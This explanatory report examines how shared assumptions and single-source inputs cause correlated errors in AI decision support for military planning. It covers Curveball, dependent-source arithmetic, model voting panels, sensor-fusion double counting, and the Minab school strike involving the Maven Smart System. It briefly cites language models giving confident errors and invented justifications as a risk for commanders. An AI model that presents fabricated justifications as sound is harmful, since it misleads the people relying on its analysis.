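# Errors from shared assumptions and single-source inputs in AI decision support for military planning

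## What planners assume, and what AI systems supply

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information or propose options for human decision-makers. Military staffs use such systems to merge intelligence from many sensors, summarise reports, rank targets and draft plans. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report in *AI Decision Support Systems* that US forces are moving from testing these systems, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, to using them in operations, most recently in Iran. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not software that advises the people who use them.

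When several AI tools, or several answers from one tool, rest on the same origin, an error at the origin appears in all of them. The error is hard to notice because the agreement looks like good evidence, and staff who see it will tend to trust the answers more. A single-source input is information that rests on one origin, however many documents or systems repeat it. A shared assumption is a belief common to several models, databases or analysts, so none of them can check the others on it. It can do similar damage even when they have no source document in common.

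### From a mission to a plan

A commander's staff is the group of officers who plan how to carry out an order. The US Army calls its procedure for this the military decision-making process. Allied staffs work from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). The steps have different names but come in much the same order.

In an invented example, a brigade receives orders to cross a river and hold the far bank by Friday. The staff starts with mission analysis, working out what the order requires, what troops and time the brigade has, what the ground allows, and what the enemy is doing. Some of the answers are facts. For example, a photograph from this morning shows one bridge standing. But nobody has checked whether it will carry tanks, and the staff cannot know whether it will still be standing on Friday. The staff must take a position on both points to continue planning,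 so it writes down two planning assumptions, which are statements that planners treat as true without proof.

Next the staff drafts several courses of action, or candidate plans for carrying out the mission. The brigade might rush the bridge, lay pontoons upstream, or feint at the bridge and cross elsewhere. The staff war-games each option by playing out the enemy's likely replies, then compares the results for speed, losses and risk. The commander picks one and the staff turns it into orders. By then the statement about tanks and the bridge may be several documents back, but the whole plan can still depend on it.

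Doctrine therefore sets criteria for what staffs should list as assumptions. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, a guide for staffs, describes a critical assumption as likely to be true and necessary for continued planning. It tells the staff to try to turn the assumption into a fact, either by sending out a request for information or by adding the question to the intelligence collection plan. The guide also says that staffs very often just list many things that are probably true. An earlier definition from US joint doctrine, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, likewise requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

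The test of necessity keeps out assumptions that would not change the plan. If the brigade would cross the same way whether or not the enemy commander is popular with his troops, the staff does not need to assume anything about his popularity. Checking such assumptions could also divert patrols and drones from the bridge. The test of plausibility keeps planners from assuming that a problem they need to plan for will not arise. If the staff assumes the enemy will leave the bridge alone, its plan will be simple but probably bad.

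Neither test checks where a belief came from, so an assumption can be necessary and plausible and still rest on a single source. The plausibility test may even make things worse, because people judge plausibility against what they already believe, and a belief the whole staff shares will always seem plausible to them. The duty to turn assumptions into facts should catch this, but it does so only if the request for information reaches a new source. If the staff took the bridge's strength from an engineering database and the request is answered from the same database, the assumption will count as a fact even though nobody has looked at the bridge.

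The distinction between fact and assumption is also less clear than it sounds. The Small Wars Journal primer gives as a sample fact that an adversary's military doctrine has a concept for using weapons of mass destruction early in a conflict. Somebody had to obtain, translate and interpret that doctrine, so the planners are recording somebody else's judgement as a fact.

### What the software does at each step

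During mission analysis, AI systems mainly provide data fusion, which combines different kinds of observations into one picture. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example in which a system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby. The system then presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options using only aircraft already on station, and the new option has a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm.

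AI tools for drafting whole courses of action are less mature. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) uses an experimental system, COA-GPT, as his main example. He sees the appeal in speed and the number of options a staff can consider. He also warns that such a system learns from past cases, and an enemy may do something unprecedented.

Older decision-support software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can explain why. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes what machine learning changes in its own observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. A learning system identifies a missile by how closely an object resembles the things labelled "missile" in the examples it learned from. It still relies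 on assumptions to give meaning to the data, but it may have formed them itself. The more complex its task, the more assumptions it contains and the harder they are to show to a user. An early mistake can also cascade through every later function. Since one system may combine several analyses into a single output, the user may be left to decide only whether to rely on it.

Much of the newer software contains a language model, a program that writes an answer by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. It can summarise forty patrol reports in a minute, but it can also state false things as fluently as true ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) lists confident errors and invented justifications among the risks for commanders.

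A model's training data is the text it learned from, typically a large share of the public web plus books and other collections. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. The trained model contains patterns from the text, but generally no record of which document a given pattern came from.

In retrieval-augmented generation, search software finds the stored documents that most closely match a question and gives them to a language model with the question, and the model answers from them. A staff can therefore get answers from last night's reports, which are too recent to be in the model's training data, and can open the documents to check. If five of the stored documents derive from one report, the model may well receive all five.

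Military data make these weaknesses worse. CSET notes that combat data are scarce and that the data commanders do have are skewed by sensor locations, enemy deception and how people use social media. There may be few sources on a given question, in which case several tools will rely on the same ones.

### Three kinds of dependence

The ICRC recommends that users be able to cross-check a system's output against another source of information. This advice is sound as long as the other source is independent of the system's own sources and assumptions, but it may fail to be independent in at least three ways.

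Several tools may draw on the same record. In the river example, the route planner marks the bridge as fit for tanks, the digital map shows it in green, and an assistant that summarises documents gives the bridge's limit as seventy tonnes. All three took the figure from one line in an engineering database. If a clerk once typed seventy instead of seventeen, all three are wrong. Planners can guard against this by tracing the figure back to that line, but not by buying a fourth tool.

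Several answers may come from the same model, or from models with the same training data. Suppose the staff asks three assistants how the enemy usually defends a river, and all three answer that he masses his guns behind the crossing. Two of the assistants may run on the same model, and the third may have learned from much the same books and articles. In that case they agree because of the model and training data they already shared before the staff asked, and there is no common record that an officer can open and correct.

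The people and the doctrine that frame the question may also share a belief. If everyone in the headquarters assumes the enemy will fight at the bridge, they will ask every tool some version of where the guns near the bridge are. Even if the tools were accurate and independent of one another, the staff would miss a force waiting upstream. Gallitelli gives the example of Vietnam, where the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even honest counts would not have measured the enemy's determination to keep fighting. According to a later history he cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure was effective, so an institution's reporting can apparently rest on a belief that few of its members hold.

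Random error, by contrast, shrinks with averaging, in proportion to the square root of the number of independent measurements. If a hundred soldiers each pace out the length of the bridge and are off by about two metres, some long and some short, their errors largely cancel and the average will be off by only about twenty centimetres. If all hundred instead use the same faulty tape, which reads a metre too long, the average converges on the wrong length, and further measurements only make the staff surer of it. Most real sources fall somewhere between these two cases, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly extra reports lose their value as they come to depend on one another.

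### Curveball

Such errors predate AI. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, though in earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. They changed their judgement largely because of a claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, hidden from inspectors. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of such laboratories.

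The WMD Commission, a presidential commission, later reviewed the agencies' files. Its *Case Study* (2005) traces the claim almost entirely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused the Americans direct access until 2004. It passed his statements to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without vetting him. The Pentagon service saw itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, who could judge little more than whether his story was technically plausible and fitted what they knew.

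Three other sources had each provided one report on mobile facilities, and at the time these seemed to corroborate his. One of the three retracted his statement in 2003. Another came through an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon's intelligence service issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. Because it never recalled his report, analysts were using it again by July. The identity of the third remained unknown to the Americans. The estimate attributed its judgement to "multiple sensitive sources", but the evidence consisted of roughly a hundred reports from one man and three doubtful ones from other people.

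Hardly anyone who read the intelligence could have known how far it depended on one man. The WMD Commission found that analysts could not tell from most CIA reports whether a series came from one person repeating himself or from several people who agreed. In the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence paper that the president receives each morning, repeated items on one topic gave an impression of mounting confirmation even when they all came from a single source. The officials who coordinated the estimate did not know how far it relied on him. In the autumn of 2002, the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that other streams of reporting supported the case.

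The effect was even stronger between countries, where allied services exchanged intelligence, and sometimes finished analysis, without naming their sources. When several services unknowingly rely on the same person and then share their conclusions, the same report returns through several channels and readers mistake it for independent confirmation. This is called circular reporting. The WMD Commission lists such sharing as one reason Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

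A shared belief kept analysts from correcting the claim. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and the analysts' working hypothesis was that it was doing so again. The commission thought this was reasonable until it hardened into a presumption. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used, analysts suggested that the Iraqis had built it to deceive them. One CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searching by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. After the invasion, Coalition forces captured two trailers that were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. Curveball, shown photographs, picked out components like those he had described, and so helped to confirm his own claim.

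The WMD Commission found that the checks around the source had broken down, and it rejects the explanation that he was simply a good liar, because human sources deceive intelligence services now and then. One man's lie appeared to have broad support because of how the agencies copied, labelled and passed on what he said. Retrieval software would have retrieved the same reports as almost a hundred separate documents, and it could not have grouped them by source if nothing in them identified the source they shared. An error of this kind spreads from one origin into the databases, document stores and training data that several tools share. The tools then give answers that seem to confirm one another, and the error becomes a planning assumption on which a course of action rests.

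## Why several dependent reports are worth little more than one

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

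The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of the CIA's early experiments with the theorem, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

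In the river example, suppose the staff thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the bridge has demolition charges on it. A villager then tells a patrol that he saw engineers working underneath it. The staff thinks it would get such a report 60 per cent of the time if there were charges and 15 per cent if there were none, since the engineers might have been doing repairs. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, the odds go from 0.25 to 1, and the probability rises to 50 per cent. If a drone photograph and an intercepted radio call then also suggest that there are charges, each with a ratio of 4, the odds rise to 16 and the probability to 94 per cent.

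Now suppose that the three items are the patrol's report, a daily summary that repeats it, and a language model's answer based on the summary. Once the patrol has filed its report, the summary will mention engineers under the bridge whether or not there are charges on it. The summary therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the model's answer, and neither changes the odds. The probability should stay at 50 per cent. A staff that multiplies the odds by 4 for each item will be 94 per cent sure, although all three items rest on what one villager said.

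The staff may multiply the original ratios only if the reports are conditionally independent, which means that if one already knew whether there were charges, one report would not change the probability of the others. Independent reports still tend to agree, but only because the truth affects all of them. Many real reports are partly dependent. A second analyst who looks at the same photograph can catch the first analyst's mistakes but cannot see what the camera missed. If the second reading has a ratio of 2 given the first, it will raise a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, not to 80.

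The weight of a report depends on which reports the staff already has. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour before invading it. By the time troops move to the border, the analyst has read the warnings and the propaganda and believes that the big power will either invade or apply every pressure short of invasion. Troop movements fit both, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, although someone who had read nothing else would see them as strong evidence of invasion.

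The CIA used the rule in regular reports in the 1970s, including a series on possible Arab-Israeli hostilities. Schweitzer explains in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that analysts submitted items of evidence, a coordinator merged them into one list, and each analyst estimated how likely each item was under each hypothesis. An analyst who thought two items overlapped was supposed to rate only one of them. This is a good instruction, but it works only if analysts can see the overlap. In one of Schweitzer's examples, an Israeli minister's remark about an economy of "war and scarcity" raises the probability of an attack on Syria from 10 to 12 per cent. Eleven copies of the remark, each rated as new evidence, would raise it past 50 per cent. If each of Curveball's almost 100 reports had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, an analyst who treated them all as independent would multiply the odds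 by nearly 14,000.

### The effective number of sources

Applying Bayes' rule requires a fresh judgement about every report. The correlation between the sources' errors, r, is a simpler way to summarise partial dependence. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together.

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, such as the length of the bridge, and the staff averages their answers. Each source is right on average, and its error has variance v, which is the average of the squared error. The errors of any two sources have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. Here there are n variances of v each and n(n − 1) covariances of rv each. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n squared, so the variance of the average is

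v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent sources would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m, the effective number of sources, is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the dependent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. Ten sources with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a very large number of sources counts as no more than 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the same limit for panels of language models that grade answers.

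| Sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.1 |

Three sources at r = 0.1 are worth more than a hundred at r = 0.5. A staff therefore usually gains more from one source of a different kind than from many more of the same kind. If the hundred soldiers who paced out the bridge had all learned the same slightly wrong stride, giving their errors a correlation of 0.5, their average would be off by about 1.4 metres instead of 0.2, and adding another thousand soldiers would hardly reduce the error.

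Clemen and Winkler found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

The formula assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, which is often false. Suppose nine of ten reports are copies of one another and the tenth is independent. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.8, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.2. That is correct for a plain average, in which the copied report gets nine-tenths of the weight. But a staff that recognised the copies could merge them into one report, give the tenth equal weight, and have two sources. Finding the copies is hard for retrieval software, but it can recover information that a plain average loses.

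### When models vote

A staff can also put a yes-or-no question to several models and take the majority answer. Suppose each of three models is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 2.7 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three are wrong in 0.1 per cent. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases, far less often than any one model.

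Suppose that half of each model's errors come from a common cause, such as a false record in the training data of all three. In 5 per cent of cases the common cause operates and all three models are wrong. In the other 95 per cent each model errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 per cent. In those cases the majority is wrong 0.8 per cent of the time. Altogether the majority is wrong in about 5.8 per cent of cases, twice as often as with independent models.

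Adding more models would not help much. Nine independent models would produce a wrong majority in fewer than one case in a thousand, but nine affected by the common cause would still do so in 5 per cent of cases. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls only to the share of cases in which the common factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

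The common cause affects unanimous answers even more. When three independent models agree, they are wrong about 0.14 per cent of the time, but with the common cause they are wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. An officer who required unanimity as a safeguard would gain almost nothing over a simple majority.

The gap is much larger with bigger panels. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all fourteen would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In the simulation, a hidden common factor links their answers. With a correlation of 0.2 in that factor's effect, they are all wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 70. The independent case serves as a null model, a statistical baseline for how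 much agreement to expect. At least two advisers would dissent on about 95 per cent of questions if they were independent, but they do so on only 63 per cent when the correlation is 0.5. Tools that disagree less often than their individual accuracy would predict may therefore share a cause of error. The panels are synthetic, so these results illustrate the arithmetic but do not measure how correlated real models are.

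*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number of sources alone does not determine how a vote will turn out. For example, a large group of models might each err 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.11 between their errors, which limits their effective number to about nine. This could happen because all the models copy one answer in 11 per cent of cases and err independently in the rest. A tenth of the copied answers are wrong, so about 1.1 per cent of majorities will be wrong however many models vote. The same correlation could also arise if the models make no errors on half the questions and err independently 20 per cent of the time on the other, harder half. In that case, the majority will almost always be right if enough models vote. The staff therefore needs to know why its sources err together as well as how often.

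### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers who build sensor networks met this problem long before language models. Many such networks have no central computer. Each node, such as a radar or a station that interprets aerial photographs, combines its own observations with its neighbours' estimates and passes on the result. The network can keep working if it loses a node, and engineers can add a sensor without redesigning the rest. But a node may receive an estimate without a list of the observations behind it.

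*Method and Apparatus for Fusing Signals with Partially Known Independent Error Components* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2004), a patent, gives an example from battle management. A photo-reconnaissance node sends out a list of possibly important features. The list passes through several nodes to one that estimates troop positions, where the software finds that one feature could be a tank battalion preparing to move. This is only one of many possible readings, but a battalion would matter so much that the node sends out a low-confidence warning. The warning reaches the photo node, which checks its pictures of the place, finds a feature that fits, and reports a tank battalion with high confidence. The troop-position node counts this report as confirmation, although it is based on the same feature in the same pictures, and calls for an aggressive response.

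The same loop could form in a headquarters if someone saves a language model's summary in the document store that the model retrieves from. Double counting can also happen without a loop. In another of Julier and Uhlmann's examples, software in a chemical plant calculates the temperature of a reaction from a pressure gauge. The two figures always agree because one is calculated from the other, and an operator who treats them as separate evidence may be too confident that the reaction is stable. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that two streams of measurements can be correlated because they use the same map or start from the same prior belief.

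To fuse two independent estimates of the same quantity, software adds their precisions (one divided by variance). Two estimates of variance 4 each have a precision of 0.25, which add to 0.5, so the fused estimate has variance 2. But if the second estimate is just the first one returned to its sender, the true variance is still 4. If the software counted that estimate ten times, the stated variance would fall to 0.4 without any new observation.

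This false confidence also makes the estimate harder to correct. When the software combines an old estimate of variance 4 with a new, independent observation of variance 4, the observation should get half the weight. If the software wrongly assigns the old estimate a variance of 0.4, the observation gets only 9 per cent. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) shows the effect in a simulation where a truck and a car track a van and exchange their estimates. When the software ignores the correlation, it understates the uncertainty in the van's course so much that its estimate overshoots the junction where the van turns.

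Julier's lecture slides, *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*, describe network designs that avoid double counting. One sends every raw observation to every node, which takes a great deal of bandwidth. Another allows only one path between any two nodes, so that software on each link can track the information the two nodes share and subtract it, but this leaves no spare path if a link fails. A staff's reporting channels usually have loops, and Julier reports that in a network with loops, no method that uses only local information can be both optimal and free of overconfidence.

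### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann developed covariance intersection for cases in which nobody knows how far the errors of two estimates are correlated. For a single quantity, let the estimates be a and b, with variances A and B. The fused estimate c and its variance C are

1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

c = C × (ω × a/A + (1 − ω) × b/B)

The software chooses ω, a weight between 0 and 1, to make C as small as possible. When an estimate describes several quantities, covariance matrices replace the variances. Ordinary fusion uses the same equations but gives both estimates a weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so information that both estimates contain counts only once. With A = B = 4, the right-hand side of the first equation is 1/4 for any ω, so C = 4, which is correct if the two estimates carry the same information.

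Covariance intersection is too cautious when the estimates are independent. Averaging two independent estimates that each have a variance of 4 gives a variance of 2, but the method still reports 4. When one estimate of a single quantity has a lower variance than the other, the method returns that estimate and ignores the other. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats its inputs as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain.

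Covariance intersection helps more when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor measures a vehicle's north-south position with variance 1 and its east-west position with variance 9, and a second sensor does the reverse. The method gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. This is twice the variance that fusion assuming independent errors would give, but the total variance is much lower than that of either sensor alone.

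There is little room to improve on this without knowing more about the sources. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. Partial knowledge of the correlation allows a better result. Julier and Uhlmann's patent covers a version of the method that divides each estimate's error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be correlated. If two estimates each have a variance of 4, and half of each variance is known to be independent, the fused variance is 3 instead of 4. Keeping records of where information came from can therefore make an estimate more precise as well as safer.

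Covariance intersection protects against false confidence created by fusion, provided that the input variances are not understated. If two databases both repeat the clerk's mistyped figure of seventy tonnes, give or take one, the method will still return that figure with the same margin. Most of what a planning staff reads has no variance attached, so the staff could not use the formula. The staff can still follow the same principle by giving two reports of unknown origin no more weight than the better one alone until someone has traced their sources.

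### Estimating the correlation

To calculate the effective number of sources, a staff needs a value for r, which it can estimate only from past cases in which it later learned the truth. Combat provides few such cases. With thirty cases and a measured r of 0.5, the usual 95 per cent interval for normally distributed errors runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so ten sources could be worth anywhere from 1.3 to four independent ones. Estimating r is even harder for yes-or-no errors, because a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time will make only about three errors in thirty cases.

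Researchers can also mistake correlated answers for correlated errors. Two accurate, independent models will both report a tank when one is present and no tank when none is, so their answers will be strongly correlated even though their errors are not. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for each true state. Two of its models seemed far more correlated than the others when it pooled all the items, but the difference disappeared when it separated the items by true state. On test questions with known answers, researchers can estimate r for language models fairly well, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provides about two effective votes.

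But an average over ordinary questions may not hold for the cases that matter most. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and lets the correlation between their errors differ between good cases, which a panel should approve, and bad cases, which it should reject. For a staff checking proposed targets, the correlation on bad cases determines how often the whole panel approves a target it should have rejected.

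A test of the three models with a common cause can mislead if it happens to contain none of the 5 per cent of cases in which that cause operates. The models' errors will then look independent, and their majority answer will seem to be wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time. In use it will be wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. In war, the enemy can also help choose the cases the models face. A decoy that fools one image classifier may well fool others trained on the same pictures, and the enemy will put it where a mistake would do the most harm.

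## An outdated record that reached a strike: the Minab school

The best documented case of one wrong record passing through an AI-supported process is the US strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, while parents were on their way to collect their children. The US military had listed the building as a target, identifying it as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The Guard's navy has a base on the same block, and the building had belonged to that base about ten years earlier.

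Counts of the dead differ, partly because foreign journalists could not reach the site and Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, AP reports. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, The New York Times (2026) reported. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) quoted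 an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150 students. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it is based on named victims.

Almost everything known about how the building became a target comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. On 11 March The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated data. President Trump has at different times blamed Iran and said that nobody may ever know what happened. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which cites more than two dozen current and former officials, including people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* both relay it at length.

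### The building and its entry

Satellite images show roughly when the school building was separated from the base. The New York Times dates the fence between them to between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and reports a play area on Google Earth from 2017. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were coloured blue and pink. The school also had a website.

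The US military's record of the site did not change. Military staffs draw their target lists from an authoritative target database, the official record of sites and their functions. The American database belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

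The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a report in the Los Angeles Times. Its automated successor is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times.

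The early reports differ on what the entry contained. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another said an arms depot was in the same area and did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building, which would have been a mistake about location rather than about what the building was. Later accounts, including Bloomberg's, agree that the database listed the school's own site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

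An entry like this is harder to catch than the clerk's seventy tonnes in the river example, because it was once true. An officer who traced it to its source would have found a real observation of a naval base. Tracing a record guards against copies and fabrications, but to catch this error the officer would also have had to ask how old the observation was and whether anyone had checked the site since.

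### The analyst's observation of 2019

According to Bloomberg's sources, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and commented on them. The analyst's digital tool was not connected to the target database, so the comment never reached the people who drew up targets. The Decoder adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Many outlets carry this claim, but few have their own sources. The Free Press Journal and Berliner Zeitung take it from Bloomberg. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but also mentions that the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have reprinted a Bloomberg story. AP cites its own unnamed US official, who may also have talked to Bloomberg. All this coverage may therefore come from two original sources, or possibly one.

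The accounts also differ on what the analyst noted. Bloomberg's sources say the analyst recorded changes to the site. The official who spoke to AP says the analyst identified the building as a school, but that too few people in the agencies and staffs involved learned of this. The difference matters because someone would have had to interpret a comment about new walls, while a comment that the building was a school should have been enough to take it off the list.

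Senator Kaine's office wrote to the defence secretary that after 2019 the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The letter draws on press reports, so it is not independent evidence, but The Decoder also says that the military reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A reviewer who reads only the existing entry will confirm it whether the building is a barracks or a school, so the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which it is. Repeated reviews of this kind still make the entry look more reliable.

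### Old images and bypassed warnings

Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which should have given the staff a second source. But the targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report that The Free Press Journal cites via Bloomberg.

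Pictures that were seven years old in February 2026 would date from about 2019 and should have shown the walls, entrances and football field, which commercial satellites had photographed by 2018. The pictures may have been older than the report suggests, in which case new ones would probably have revealed the mistake. Or they may have shown the changes, but nobody recognised a school. New pictures might then have helped less, because an analyst who has already read that a site is a naval facility may mistake a football field for a parade ground.

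*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal procedure, based on interviews with former military officials. A fixed site such as the Minab base is a "deliberate target", which planners select well in advance and military lawyers review. Reviewers check it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images, pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one at Minab. The comparison could have found the new walls without relying on the database entry. But on this account, it would run only if someone was already suspicious, and a reviewer with an old image and an old database entry had little reason to suspect a problem.

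CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three CNN sources. Cohen writes that two of them said the commanders did it for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

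If it is true, the commanders knew that many records were out of date, though not that one of them described a school. An alert based on a record's age requires only the date of the last check, not a second source, so the wrong label could not have affected it. But such an alert gives little information about any particular site. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 entries are old enough to trigger an alert and that five of the 400 are dangerously wrong. Each flagged entry then has a 1.25 per cent chance of being one of the five. A commander in a hurry may easily ignore the alert, even though most of the five errors might have been visible in new images of the 400 sites.

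Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the US failure to update and verify the information went beyond negligence, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects that assessment.

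### The Maven Smart System and a thousand targets

US forces plan and run operations with the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. It merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a talk in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven also picks the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action with directions of attack and munitions. The Washington Post reported that before the war Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

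Berliner Zeitung, citing Bloomberg, reports that the wrong classification entered Maven from the database along with the records of other possible targets, and that the site was among those recommended for the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, preparing a list of proposed targets had taken several hours, but with Maven much of this work took minutes. Staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, when they would once have had weeks or months. Working around the clock for five days, they would have had to finish one target every seven minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so each target may have received more time, but probably not enough for anyone to begin their own research.

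People still reviewed the target. Bloomberg counted about three dozen who took part between the first intelligence work and the launch of the first missile, including analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. The responsible commander had to decide whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions for civilians were adequate, and answered yes to both. The investigators found that people at every stage were highly confident the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard.

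Berliner Zeitung notes that not all of the three dozen people involved checked the classification for themselves, which makes them a weaker safeguard than their number suggests. A lawyer who asks whether a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target can answer correctly and still approve a strike on a school. A weapons specialist needs to know how thick the walls are, which doesn't require checking what the building is used for. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a building is a school. If they look independently, all five will miss it about 17 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same entry and the same old picture, and neither contains any hint of a school, they will miss it every time.

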